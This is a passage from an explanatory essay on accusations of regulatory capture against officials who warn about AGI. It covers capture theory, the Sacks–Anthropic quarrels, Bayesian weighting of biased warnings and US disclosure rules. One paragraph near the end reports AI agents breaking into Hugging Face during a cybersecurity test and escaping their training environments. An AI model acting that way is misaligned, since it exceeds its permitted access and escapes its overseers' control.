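# How officials try to keep AGI warnings free of the charge that they serve AI companies or their funders

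## What the accusation of capture says

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds human ability across all or nearly all cognitive tasks. Definitions vary in their details, and researchers disagree about when it will arrive. Superintelligence usually means AI far better than the best humans at nearly everything, although since autumn 2026 the Trump administration has used the word for AI in general. Some public officials (legislators and their staff, ministers, agency heads, commissioners, intelligence officers) have warned, in public or in classified briefings, that AGI may come soon or cause grave harm. Critics often answer that these officials are passing on a message that someone else paid for or profits from.

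The accusation is usually that a warning serves a lab or a funder. A lab is a company that develops the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. A funder is a person or foundation that pays for AI-policy work, above all Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025. The two groups overlap. Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune funds Coefficient Giving, invested early in Anthropic, and so did Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who gives partly through the Survival and Flourishing Fund. A suspicious reader can therefore trace real connections from Anthropic's early investors to the nonprofits that brief governments about AI, though whether those connections prove capture is a separate question.

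### Capture, and what it takes to show it

The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries, as a rule, acquire the regulation that governs them, and that it works mainly for their benefit. His article never uses the phrase "regulatory capture", as Carrigan and Coglianese note in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, but the phrase and the article have since become closely associated.

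Two Harvard scholars, Carpenter and Moss (2014), later proposed a stricter definition in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*. They say capture occurs when regulation moves, consistently or repeatedly, away from the public interest and toward the regulated industry, "by the intent and action of the industry itself". An industry can therefore benefit from a rule without having captured the regulator, whether through luck, a regulator's mistake or the side effect of a good rule. They ask anyone who alleges capture to give an account of the public interest definite enough to be proved wrong, show that policy shifted away from that interest, and show that the industry acted deliberately in ways that could plausibly explain a good part of the shift. They also distinguish strong capture, where the public would be better off with no regulation or a wholly new agency, from weak capture, where industry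 influence reduces the benefits of a rule but people are still better off with it. The book's contributors found that no agency they examined was close to completely captured.

AGI warnings fit this scheme badly, because a warning normally comes before there is a rule to distort or an agency to distort it. Carpenter suggested in ProMarket that one can infer the public interest from the statutes Congress has passed, but there is little federal legislation on advanced AI. People who call AGI warnings captured therefore use the word more broadly, to mean any steering of public decisions away from the public's interest and toward a private party's. That party need not be a company, since Carpenter and Moss accept that activists and unions can distort regulation too. Accusations of capture in this broader sense are easier to make and much harder to settle.

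Capture can also happen without payment. Cultural capture works through shared background, social ties or reliance on one group for information; James Kwak wrote about it in a chapter on the financial crisis for the Carpenter and Moss volume. A conflict of interest is narrower than capture. It is a private interest that could sway an official's or expert's judgement. The conflict is real if the interest exists and bears on the decision, as when a regulator owns shares in the firm she regulates. It is apparent if an outsider could reasonably suspect one, whether or not it exists. Because voters cannot see an official's bank statements, the appearance of a conflict causes most of the political damage.

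### Four charges that travel together

Accusers seldom specify which of several quite different things they mean.

The bluntest charge is that an interested party pays the official's salary or supplies the people who write her briefings. Critics have made this charge about the Horizon fellows, whom a nonprofit that receives Open Philanthropy money places in congressional offices. Grant databases and payroll records can show whether most of it is true.

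Officials can also be accused of going easy on a lab, or echoing it, in the hope that it will hire them. Carpenter and Moss cite an American telecommunications commissioner who cast pivotal votes in a series of industry-friendly decisions and, just over a year later, left for a vice-presidency at a company her agency regulated. They write that capture is plausible there, but that plausibility "lies quite a distance from proof". They compare the case to that of a son who quarrelled with his father days before somebody murdered the father, which gives detectives good reason to look at the son but isn't enough to convict him. AI companies are open about hiring former officials. Amodei (2025), in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership*, wrote that every major AI company, his own included, had hired policy experts from both parties and from recent administrations.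 Ben Buchanan, who advised President Biden's White House on AI, also faced questions about ties between government and interested parties. Hoping for a job leaves no record, so this charge is much harder to confirm or dismiss than one about salaries.

A third possibility involves no money. An official may get all her facts from the labs, because the labs have them. When a Senate subcommittee took evidence on China and AI in December 2025, one of the statements came from Anthropic's head of national security (Chhabra 2025, *Countering China’s Challenge to American AI Leadership*). It was proper for the senators to ask, but a senator who later issues her own warning is relying in part on what a company chose to tell her. Even David Sacks, the venture capitalist who was President Trump's AI and crypto adviser and then a leader of his science council, was in this position. "I don't see what you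 see in the lab," he wrote to the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI on 13 September 2026, in a post that Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026) reprinted at length. This is a plain case of cultural capture, which can affect honest officials as easily as crooked ones.

The last charge, capture, can be made even against an official who is sincere, unpaid and well informed. The claim is that her warning invites safety rules that the largest labs can afford to follow and their rivals cannot. There are real examples of this in other industries. Conversable Economist (2022) summarises the economist Sam Peltzman's point that even useful safety rules can favour large firms. American drug makers must prove that a new drug is safe and effective, which is much easier for big established firms than for small innovators, and the banking reforms that followed the 2008 crisis led many smaller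 banks to exit. Carpenter and Moss quote a similar claim that large textile firms stopped asking for changes to cotton dust limits once they had paid to comply.

They are not convinced that such stories show capture. Rules also persist through inertia, or because the public likes them. They also cite the economist Roger Noll's warning that every policy redistributes income, so anyone who looks for winners will find some. In the same volume's conclusion, Moss and Carpenter call the old view that incumbents buy regulators to shut out rivals "increasingly difficult to reconcile with the world as it is".

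Unlike the other three charges, the charge about incumbents is hardly about the official. She can publish her tax returns, promise never to work for a lab and consult nobody in the industry without weakening it, because its truth depends on how legislators write the rule, specifically who must comply, what compliance costs and where the threshold is set. The charge also has no bearing on whether the warning is correct, since the danger can be real even if the rule enriches Anthropic.

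### Vance in Paris, Sacks against Anthropic

On 11 February 2025, JD Vance told governments at the AI Action Summit in Paris that safety regulation could benefit incumbent companies rather than the public. It was his first major policy speech as vice president, and Fortune (2025) reported that the United States did not join a declaration on responsible AI that more than 60 countries signed. In the transcript, *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris*, Vance (2025) said that nobody would win the AI future "by hand-wringing about safety". He complained that European data-protection law imposes endless compliance costs on smaller firms, and said that those pushing hardest for strict rules were very often those who already had the advantage in the market. When a "massive incumbent" asks for safety regulation, he said, leaders should ask whether the rule would benefit the public or the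 incumbent.

Vance's question is fair, and he left it open. Sacks answered it by naming Anthropic. As early as May 2025 he had said on his podcast that the company chased headlines with the most sensational version of concerns that could be legitimate. Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (December 2026), a partisan tribute, records the remarks, including a concession that later retellings tend to omit, that loss of control and mass unemployment were "legitimate things to worry about". He objected to the degree of alarm, which he thought had no evidence behind it, and to what he saw as an agenda.

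The open quarrel began in October 2025, when Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, published an essay describing AI as "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine" (quoted by 404 Media). Sacks replied on X that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and was principally responsible for a "state regulatory frenzy" that hurt startups. *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025) reports both phrases. Much of the anger was about state regulation. The White House had backed a ten-year ban on state AI laws, which Anthropic opposed as "too blunt". After the ban failed, Anthropic endorsed SB 53, a California bill that requires the largest developers to publish their safety protocols.

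Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said that Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas (The Decoder, *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*). The LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman publicly sided with Anthropic (Nolan, 2025, *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*). Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied in full on 21 October. He wrote that SB 53 exempts companies with annual revenue below $500 million, and that Anthropic had proposed an early version of that exemption. He added that startups were among Anthropic's most important customers, so harming them would make no sense. The Senate had rejected the ban on state laws by 99 votes to 1, which is hard to attribute to one company's lobbying. Amodei also quoted Vance with approval.

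Amodei's reply is mostly good on the narrow point about startups, though he overstated the exemption. Firms below the $500 million line don't have to publish a safety protocol, but if they train a model above the bill's computing threshold, they must still publish transparency reports and report critical safety incidents. Startups that train nothing on that scale don't have to do either. The reply is weaker against the subtler complaint that the exemption protects a small firm only while it stays small. Amodei also said that his company helped shape the exemption, which shows both an effort to spare rivals and a regulated company's influence on its own regulation. By Carpenter and Moss's standard that is evidence of industry action, but Sacks would still have to show that the action moved the law away from the public interest.

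Sacks and Amodei argued about this again in August 2026. Sacks now described federal oversight as a "DMV for AI", after the state motor-vehicle offices that Americans associate with queues. He attributed the idea of a body modelled on the one through which American brokers police themselves to Amodei and to Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, and called the "self" in self-regulation "a total fig leaf" for a new government agency that would approve models before release. Amodei answered on X that whether regulation entrenches big companies "really depends" on its content, and that Anthropic tries to write proposals that slow the leading labs and favour smaller competitors. He said many of the rules it had backed exempt firms below a set revenue or training budget. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*, agreed with Amodei's logic. He wrote that restaurant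 chains probably do find food-safety rules easier to meet than family businesses do, but that San Francisco still has more than 3,000 restaurants and its diners are better off with the rules. Carpenter and Moss would call such an advantage for large firms weak capture at most.

Some critics on the left also distrust the labs' motives. In *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, published in The New Republic, Noah (2026) thought Trump foolish to say that AI needed no regulation, but was equally unwilling to leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. Other critics on the left argue that talk of AGI draws attention away from the harm AI already does through biased automated decisions, surveillance and worse working conditions. On this view, a lab benefits from the warning even if no rule ever follows, because legislators spend their hearings on a machine that does not yet exist and leave alone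 the products on sale. Sacks, by contrast, suspects the labs of wanting regulation. The two suspicions can't both be true of the same company at the same time, though each may be true of some companies.

### From the company to the official

The attacks in Paris, in October 2025 and in August 2026 targeted a company or its chief executive. None of them alleged that a particular official had taken money, angled for a job or said anything false. Suspicion spread to officials mostly by association, and in September 2026 this happened within a week. In his post of 13 September, after Amodei and Sam Altman of OpenAI had called for slower AI development, Sacks denied that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, was independent, because it was "intertwined with Anthropic's investors and staff". The next day he told CBS News that political actors had an incentive to amplify fear of AI in an election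 season, according to Asianet Newsable's *Former Trump Adviser Tells Anthropic CEO To 'Step Aside'*. By 18 September a columnist had extended the suspicion to an agency that did not exist, predicting in Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) that its expert advisers would come from nonprofits that Anthropic's investors fund.

Each step in that sequence relies on a tie between people or a coincidence of interest. None of them shows an official changing position because of the tie, which Carpenter and Moss would want to see. The accusation still works politically. An official who says that AGI may be dangerous is saying what Anthropic says, probably learned some of it from a lab, and may well have an adviser who once held a grant, so a hostile questioner can link the warning directly to the company.

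Officials who play down the danger can face the same accusation. In Axios' *New AI battle*, a reporter asked whether Sacks was being hypocritical, since he and others on the White House AI team came from moneyed tech interests in Silicon Valley.

This charge does more harm to an official than to an academic, because an official depends on other people's trust at nearly every stage of a career. An academic loses some standing and perhaps a few invitations, but she keeps her post if she has tenure, and colleagues can check her argument regardless of who paid for it. A nominee needs Senate confirmation, and a single hearing question about a donor may lose her the votes. A career civil servant needs promotion from superiors whom the party in power appoints. Anyone working on AI needs access to the White House, classified material and the labs' unreleased models, and that access can be withdrawn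 without explanation. Legislators need colleagues from the other party, because most bills need 60 votes to get past a filibuster in the Senate. Ties to Anthropic are awkward there because its chief executive publicly backed Kamala Harris for president. Several Trump officials changed their own tone about AI risk in 2026, which made the subject safer for Republicans, but association with the company remained risky. The official's agency may also be at risk, since Carpenter and Moss observe that people who allege capture very often go on to demand that the agency be abolished.

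## When an interested party's warning still counts as evidence

The accusation of capture is an argument in four steps. An official depends on a lab or a funder for her pay, her next job or her facts. That party gains if people believe her warning. She therefore warns because of that party, and listeners should ignore her. Any of these steps can be wrong, and the last doesn't follow even if the first three are true. A warning from an interested source is usually weaker evidence, and simple arithmetic shows how much weaker.

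### How far officials depend on the labs

Officials' dependence on AI companies is easiest to establish when it concerns information. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), a legal article, lists rapid innovation, firms that know more than their regulators and concentrated resources as conditions that make regulatory capture more likely, and AI has all three. For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed AI policy experts in early 2024. Agenda-setting, meaning companies' influence over which problems officials discuss, came up in 15 of the 17 interviews. Companies' control of information, mostly by withholding it, came up in nine. Even so, most of the experts did not think American AI policy was already captured.

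Officials also have sources that the companies don't control. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) analysed 2,664 public comments that organisations and individuals had sent to federal agencies about AI. For comments of the same length, universities, civil society groups, trade associations and government bodies cited 1.7 to 2.4 times as many sources as businesses did. The researchers found little support for the idea that comments alone let companies capture regulators through information, but they grant that industry has an enormous advantage in lobbying, the media and congressional testimony. Universities that cite good sources may also still know nothing about models that labs haven't released.

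### Whether labs gain when people believe the warning

The classic account of why a firm might want costly rules is *Bootleggers and Baptists*, which the economist Bruce Yandle wrote in 1983 while he was executive director of the US Federal Trade Commission. When he reviewed proposed regulations in the 1970s, he was surprised to find that some industry representatives feared he would succeed in getting the regulations dropped. The paper explains this as the result of a coalition. Baptists support laws that close bars on Sundays because they think drinking is wrong, and bootleggers support the same laws because they sell more when the bars are shut. The R Street Institute, an American think tank, has applied this to AI, with safety advocates as the Baptists, which would make the labs the bootleggers.

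AI companies do have something to gain from warning about AGI. In the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound alarm on AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, the PitchBook analyst Harrison Rolfes said that the big labs were building a moat and using safety as the reason for it, just as they prepared to sell shares to the public. Conrad Stosz, who used to lead the US government's AI-testing unit, noted that the companies were not asking for more oversight from that unit and wanted to choose their own evaluators. Companies also gain prestige from making something that might be too powerful to control. AlgorithmWatch's *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* describes weak regulation as another gain. It links talk of extinction in 2023 with praise for voluntary rules and a later push to water down the EU's AI Act.

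Warnings also cost the labs money. OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models in September 2026. Townhall's columnist, who thinks the labs want protection from competitors, mentions a report that Anthropic's share filing would list backlash against AI as a risk to investors, and the company's own warnings presumably add to that backlash. Export controls hold back Chinese competitors, but they also shrink the foreign market for American chips and computing power.

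Large AI companies do not all spread alarm about AI, as they would if it were simply profitable. In March 2025 several AI companies published their replies to the Trump administration's request for advice on its AI plan. According to Transformer's *What AI companies want from Trump*, Anthropic asked for tighter export controls and said that if the government had evidence of critical national security risks, it should require tests. Google complained that policymakers had paid "disproportionate attention to the risks" and opposed broad disclosure requirements. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius et al., 2026) examined 100 articles published around the negotiations on the EU's AI Act and three international AI summits, and found 249 instances of what it classes as corporate capture. The dominant narrative was that regulation stifles innovation. *A Framework for the Private Governance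 of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues against a central AI regulator, but it also notes that large technology firms have often exploited existing regulation rather than sought new barriers.

Wei and colleagues heard much the same. Most of their interviewees feared rules that were too weak, or no rules, and only three talked about companies using policy to affect competition. One economist thought regulatory barriers to entry hardly matter when a training run already costs a billion dollars. Another said that moats weren't yet a goal because AI developers had not successfully commercialised their products. That point was fair in early 2024 but is weak now that the leading labs are heading for the stock market.

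Wei and colleagues report that many companies that support regulation in public support it much less in private. If so, a lab can gain when people believe a warning but lose when they act on it. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024 and now runs a safety advocacy group, told the Associated Press that the labs' talk was a way to "dissipate and redirect" political will. How much labs gain from an official's warning therefore depends on what she asks for. If she asks for voluntary commitments and evaluators chosen by the labs, she is requesting roughly what they have offered. Labs have much less reason to welcome a demand for liability or for government inspectors who can block a release.

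### From interest to cause, and from cause to truth

Even if a lab gains from an official's warning, it doesn't follow that she warns because of the lab. Her speech may match a company's press release because she has read the same papers, or because she has held the view for years. The LessWrong post *reverse regulatory capture* recommends one way to find out, which is to look up what a person said before she had anything to gain.

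An official can pass that check even if funding has skewed which warnings legislators hear. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that companies can support people whose sincere commitments happen to match their own, "rather than paying them to change their view". Nobody in that arrangement is lying. But if labs and funders help worried people into government and don't help the unworried, legislators will hear more warnings than they otherwise would, whether or not the danger is real. A search of bank records won't reveal this, because the money affected who was in a position to warn legislators, not what that person believed.

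Even if the lab did cause the warning, calling it false for that reason would be the genetic fallacy, which is judging a claim by where it came from. For example, drinking may harm people even if bootleggers profit from Sunday closing laws. If an official publishes a test that anyone can repeat, her motives don't matter, because listeners can rely on the test. But most listeners can't repeat the test or haven't seen one, and they believe the warning partly because she gave it. Her motives then affect how much weight they should give her word.

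### What a warning is worth

The weight of a warning is a ratio. Its top is the probability that this official would warn if the danger were real, and its bottom is the probability that she would warn if it were not. To use it, a listener takes the odds she gave the danger beforehand and multiplies them by the ratio:

odds after the warning = odds before × P(warning if danger) ÷ P(warning if no danger)

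Suppose a legislator initially sees a 10% chance that a grave AGI danger is near, or odds of 1 to 9. The numbers in this example are illustrative, because nobody has measured how often officials warn when such a danger is near or when it is not.

| Official | Warns if danger is real | Warns if it isn't | Ratio | Belief after a warning | Belief after silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.6 | 0.1 | 6 | 40% | 5% |
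| Captured | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 14% | 3% |
| Warns against her own interest | 0.3 | 0.02 | 15 | 63% | 7% |

If 100 of 1,000 such situations involve a real danger, the independent official warns in 60 of those and in 90 of the 900 safe ones, so 60 of her 150 warnings are right, or 40%. The captured official warns in 90 of the dangerous situations but also in 540 of the safe ones, so only 90 of her 630 warnings are right, or about 14%. The official with a reason to keep quiet warns in only 30 of the dangerous situations and 18 of the safe ones. She misses 70 real dangers, but her warnings are the most persuasive because 30 of the 48 are right, or about 63%.

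So a warning from a captured official should count for less. Ignoring it altogether would be correct only if the ratio were exactly 1, meaning she was just as likely to warn when there was no danger as when there was. The ratio can fall below 1 if listeners think a warning is more likely when there is nothing to fear. Cohen, Redlawsk and Pierce (2013), in *The Effect of Biased Communications On Both Trusting and Suspicious Voters*, describe similar scenarios in elections, where a rational voter who hears bad things about a candidate ends up liking him more.

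As the last column shows, the legislator's belief falls to 3% when the captured official says nothing, lower than after anyone else's silence, because that official almost always finds something to be alarmed about. Political scientists know this effect from studying advisers. Randall Calvert showed in 1985 that, under certain reasonable conditions, a rational decision maker may do best to consult sources that lean her own way. Myers (1998), in *When biased advice is a good thing*, applied Calvert's model to foreign policy. She argued that an unexpected recommendation from a biased adviser alerts a leader to a danger in a way that a neutral adviser cannot. One example is a hawk who advises against a war. For AI, it would be an official known for dismissing safety worries who starts to voice them.

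The table treats a warning as something an official either gives or doesn't, but in practice she can also choose how alarming to make it. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Sobel and Crawford, 1982) offers a model of that choice. A well-informed sender advises a receiver with somewhat different aims, in a setting economists call cheap talk, where the sender faces no direct penalty for what she says and the receiver can't check it. An MIT OpenCourseWare lecture (2024) explains that the sender can reveal everything if their interests are identical, and that her words carry no information if their interests are directly opposed. When their interests partly align, Sobel and Crawford found, she can credibly say only which of a few broad ranges the truth falls in.

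A standard textbook case shows how a biased warning can still be informative. Suppose the danger is somewhere from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely. Legislators want their response to match it, a lab wants the response to be 0.1 higher, and both dislike a miss in proportion to its square. Legislators can't rely on exact figures, because the lab would add a bit, legislators would subtract it, and the lab would add more. But they can believe a lab that says only "low" when the danger is below 0.3 and "high" when it is above. They then respond at 0.15 or 0.65, the middle of each range. At a danger of exactly 0.3, the lab would like a response of 0.4, which is equally far from both, so it has no reason to shade the report. With that much bias, no more detailed report is believable, and if the lab wanted the response to be 0.25 higher or more, no report would be.

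In this model, legislators learn something when a lab says the danger is high, though "high" covers 70% of the scale. They learn no more from a precise forecast of a date or probability that they cannot check. The model also assumes that legislators know how biased the lab is, which they rarely do.

If a critic would call an official captured whether or not she was, his accusation is not evidence that she is. Wei and colleagues doubt the sincerity of some of these accusations, particularly when they come from companies that seem to benefit, and cite the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz among their examples. The LessWrong post proposes equal scepticism towards firms that lobby for regulation and firms that lobby against it, which seems right. That scepticism doesn't clear anyone who is accused, because an accuser with a motive can still be correct.

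### Three officials and one briefing

Warnings are much stronger evidence when they come from several people who reached their views separately. Warnings from three independent officials, each with a likelihood ratio of 6, multiply the odds by 6 × 6 × 6, or 216. The legislator who began at 10% ends at about 96%.

Suppose instead that one lab briefed all three officials, that the briefing deserves a ratio of 6, and that each official repeats it. Once the lab had briefed them, the second and third warnings were certain to follow, so they add nothing, and the legislator should stay at 40%. If the briefing deserves only 1.5, because the lab would have given much the same one anyway, she should stay at 14% however many officials repeat it. This is the common-source problem, and honest officials can fall into it because they may not know that they share a source.

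Most real cases fall between officials repeating a lab's briefing and officials judging the danger independently. If each official checks the briefing against what she knows, and endorses it 80% of the time when the danger is real and 50% when it isn't, each endorsement has a likelihood ratio of 1.6. Three endorsements, combined with a briefing that has a ratio of 6, raise the legislator's estimate that the danger is real to about 73%, provided that the checks are separate.

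Legislators seldom know which case they are in. One of Wei and colleagues' interviewees called industry consensus "by far the biggest channel of influence", because governments defer to it, and trade associations can make one company's view look like everybody's. Written evidence can mislead in the same way. Tran and colleagues found that 38 of 779 commenters accounted for more than half of all self-citations, in which a commenter cites its own organisation's work. The 38 came from universities and civil society as well as business.

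Replacing an interested source with a friendlier one doesn't necessarily help. *The Choice of Political Advisors* (Migrow, Park and Squintani, 2025) models a leader who can consult a better-informed adviser with a stronger bias and an ally who has less information, or information she may already have. As the informed adviser's bias grows, the leader may do best to drop the ally, because that keeps the informed adviser truthful. She replaces the informed adviser only when the bias grows further.

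### What each practice is meant to change

Each practice officials use to counter the charge of capture can be read as an attempt to change one of these numbers or to show them to listeners.

Giving up an interest is meant to reduce false alarms. An official who sells her shares or rules out a job at a lab has one less reason to warn when nothing is wrong, so her probability of raising a false alarm should fall from the captured official's 0.6 towards the independent official's 0.1. Disclosure by itself changes neither probability, but it lets listeners see which row of the table she belongs in. Experiments can test whether they then adjust by the right amount.

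Government-run testing lets listeners check some of what a lab says. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, an economics paper, contrasts cheap talk, where a speaker can lie freely, with verifiable disclosure, where she can withhold information but not lie. Testing by public employees brings a warning closer to verifiable disclosure, since a model that can't do a dangerous thing will usually fail to do it when they test it. The lab may still withhold information, because it normally decides which models the testers see. Tests also measure existing models, so they support claims about present abilities far better than a claim that AGI is five years away.

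Intelligence agencies and unaffiliated experts are both meant to supply a second, independent source, so that the likelihood ratios can be multiplied. Spies may learn things about a Chinese programme that no American lab knows. But the public can't inspect classified sources, and if the analysts got their picture of AI from the labs, the legislator still has only one source. The same doubt applies to professors. Interviewees raised industry influence over academic research in ten of Wei and colleagues' interviews. Part of the concern was that universities lack the computing power to study large models without a company's help.

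A bipartisan commission can raise a false alarm only if people who distrust one another agree to it. Suppose each of two camps would sign a warning 70% of the time when the danger is real and 30% of the time when it isn't. One camp's signature is then about 2.3 times as likely when the danger is real as when it isn't. If both must sign, and they judge separately, a signed warning is about 5.4 times as likely. But the commission would then miss about half of the real dangers, and it may also agree on wording so mild that neither camp minds.

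Confronting a company in public is supposed to show that the official isn't trying to please it. This works only to the extent that a captured official wouldn't dare do the same, and a captured official could safely insult a lab that doesn't mind. A former sceptic who starts to warn about AGI resembles the bottom row of the table, provided that he loses something by changing his position. His warning is weaker evidence once alarm becomes popular in his own party.

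### Three tests, and the events that confound them

Nobody can observe the probabilities, so judging whether a practice worked means looking at what happened after an official used it. Three tests are useful.

- **Did the charge of capture stick?** Somebody will nearly always make it. It sticks if people outside the accuser's own circle take it up, for example when it costs the official a vote, a post or the attention of the other party.
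- **Did the claim survive checking?** A forecast of AGI may be uncheckable for years, but the figures, test results and quotations behind it are not. The claim survives if people with no stake in it look at those and find them sound.
- **Did people outside the warner's camp act on it?** Applause doesn't count. A bill, a budget line, an order or a vote from someone who had no prior reason to agree does.

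An official may be right about every fact and still never escape the charge of serving AI companies or their funders, while another may persuade Congress with a claim that later proves false.

The tests also rely on few cases, perhaps a handful for each practice, and have no control group, since nobody can rerun a hearing with a witness who kept her shares. Officials also choose their own practices. Someone with a clean reputation risks little by disclosing everything, and if people then reject the charge, her reputation may be the reason rather than the disclosure.

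The worst problem is that events also change minds. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company whose site developers use to share AI models, while taking a cybersecurity test. The Los Angeles Times report describes other agents that escaped their training environments or interacted with government websites in unexpected ways. Then in September a researcher named Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and posted a public warning. Townhall's columnist says that the post drew 165 million views and that Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill for a new AI agency within days. Legislators who grew more worried that autumn had plenty of reasons unrelated to how officials handled their own conflicts of interest.

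Suppose a break-in of that kind is four times as likely if the danger is real as if it isn't. By the same arithmetic, the break-in raises the legislator's estimate from 10% to about 31% before any official has spoken. If the captured official then gives her warning, with its ratio of only 1.5, the estimate reaches 40%, the same level the independent official's warning would have produced without the break-in. An observer who compared only the end points would wrongly conclude that the two officials were equally credible.

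The break-in didn't settle the argument about motives either. In August, after the break-in, Sacks was still accusing Anthropic's chief executive of seeking regulatory capture. An event can make a danger more believable without reducing suspicion of the people who warned about it, so the first and third tests can give opposite results for reasons unrelated to the practice.

Some comparisons are better than others. The break-in could not have affected anything legislators did before July 2026, though earlier events could have. Two officials who spoke in the same month and used different practices at least faced the same news. It also helps when a legislator names the warning that persuaded her, although she has a strong incentive to credit a bipartisan report even if a headline changed her mind.

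## Disclosing funding and giving up interests

American ethics law covers an official's own money in some detail but barely covers the money behind the institutions that trained her, lent her to the government or employ the experts she relies on. Most accusations about AGI warnings concern that second kind of money, so an official can obey every rule and still have no good answer when someone asks who paid for her views. She can disclose an interest, recuse herself from decisions that involve it, or divest, which means getting rid of it.

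### What the forms cover

Outside witnesses before House committees must file a disclosure called Truth in Testimony. The Congressional Research Service's *House Rule XI and Committee Rules That Govern Committee Markups and Hearings* (2025) sets out the current rule. Witnesses must submit a CV and list any federal grants or contracts and any foreign government payments related to the hearing that they or the body they represent received in the past 36 months, with the amounts. They must also name any organisation with an interest in the subject that they serve as a fiduciary, such as a director, officer or adviser.

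Witnesses don't have to disclose private grants on the form. A scholar whose whole salary comes from an American philanthropist with shares in an AI company can complete it truthfully without naming him. The rule applies only to people who appear in a nongovernmental capacity, so an official who testifies for her agency doesn't file the form.

Witnesses can also avoid much of the disclosure the rule requires. On the U.S. House of Representatives form, witnesses who tick "Self" instead of saying they represent an organisation need not list their employer's grants. Responsible Statecraft's *How corporate, foreign influence creeps into Congress*, published by a think tank that campaigns against military intervention, found that 90 of 137 think-tank witnesses since 2021 had ticked "Self". One of them first wrote that she represented her employer, then crossed it out. Enforcement is weak because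 only a committee member can object to a missing form, and must do so in time.

House committees can ask witnesses about private funding, as the Armed Services Committee does with money from weapons makers. A Hudson Institute fellow who testified there on drones listed Northrop Grumman, Lockheed Martin and General Atomics. The House did not extend that question to other committees when it adopted its current rules in January 2025. The Congressional Research Service's *House Rules Changes Affecting Committee Procedure in the 119th Congress (2025-2026)* (2025) lists no change to witness disclosure.

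The Senate has no chamber-wide equivalent. Its committees generally want written testimony at least a day ahead, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Senate Committee Hearings* (2026), which mentions no duty to report funding. Nor must the witness's employer fill the gap, since American law does not make think tanks or nonprofits publish their donors, as POGO's *Foreign Influence at the Witness Table?* points out. (POGO is the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group.)

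Congress has mostly worried about foreign donors. In 2021 Jim Banks, then a Republican congressman from Indiana, proposed that witnesses report all funding from foreign governments, parties and state-owned bodies, even if it paid for work unrelated to the hearing. Axios' *First look* (2021) reported that his office had Chinese influence in mind. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Foreign Funding Transparency Act* (2026), which a committee sent to the full House in August, would require certain tax-exempt organisations to report foreign contributions. Neither measure would reveal a grant from Open Philanthropy, an American funder.

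Senior executive-branch officials file public financial reports, many lower-ranking officials file confidential ones, and members of Congress and their senior staff report to their own chambers. A public report lists the filer's shares, outside income, positions and any agreement about a future job, with values in broad ranges. The filer names the employer that paid her but not that employer's donors.

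In the executive branch, criminal law makes recusal a duty. Section 208 of title 18 bars an official from working on a "particular matter" that would affect her own finances or those of her spouse, her minor children, or an organisation that employs her or is negotiating to hire her. A matter is particular if it focuses on specific parties or on an identifiable group, such as makers of advanced chips, so a speech about the dangers of AGI does not count. The person who appointed her can waive the ban in writing after finding the interest too small to be likely to affect the integrity of her work.

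Congressional staff have much more freedom. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Constitution, Jefferson's Manual, and the Rules of the House of Representatives* bars certain staff from contacting agencies about nonlegislative matters that affect a company in which they have a significant financial interest. Drafting a bill is legislative work, so the ban doesn't cover it.

Under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970, a university or nonprofit can lend an employee to a federal agency, normally for up to two years at first. Her employer usually keeps paying her salary, and the agency may reimburse all, part or none of it. While on loan she must obey section 208, which also bars her from working on particular matters that affect her employer's finances, but doesn't cover her employer's donors.

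### From a grant to a hearing

Testimony from the RAND Corporation, a large policy research institute, illustrates these gaps. In April 2023 Open Philanthropy gave RAND $5.5 million to study risks from advanced AI, and in May it gave another $10 million for biosecurity. Both grants were for RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, to spend at his discretion. Matheny recommended licensing for AI to the House Science Committee that year, and the House form didn't require him to mention either grant. In September a RAND scientist, Jeff Alstott, warned about existential risks from AI before a panel of the Senate, where witnesses have no such form.

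The facts about RAND come from Brendan Bordelon's Politico article *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (2023). He also reported that Alstott had sent a licensing proposal to a group of philanthropies and told them he had shared it with about 40 congressional staff from both parties. Alstott asked the philanthropies to keep the proposal and his name off the public internet. RAND said that the draft wasn't final and that its rules stop funders from influencing its findings. The rules may work, but legislators could not weigh that assurance against the grants unless someone told them about the grants.

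In September Matheny also became one of five members of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's board. RAND called him "financially disinterested". A House witness with a seat like that would probably have to list it under the fiduciary question, even if it gave her no financial stake, but could leave out $15.5 million from a foundation whose main donor owned Anthropic shares. Matheny left the trust that December, and Anthropic later said he did so to prevent conflicts with RAND's policy work.

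### The Horizon fellows

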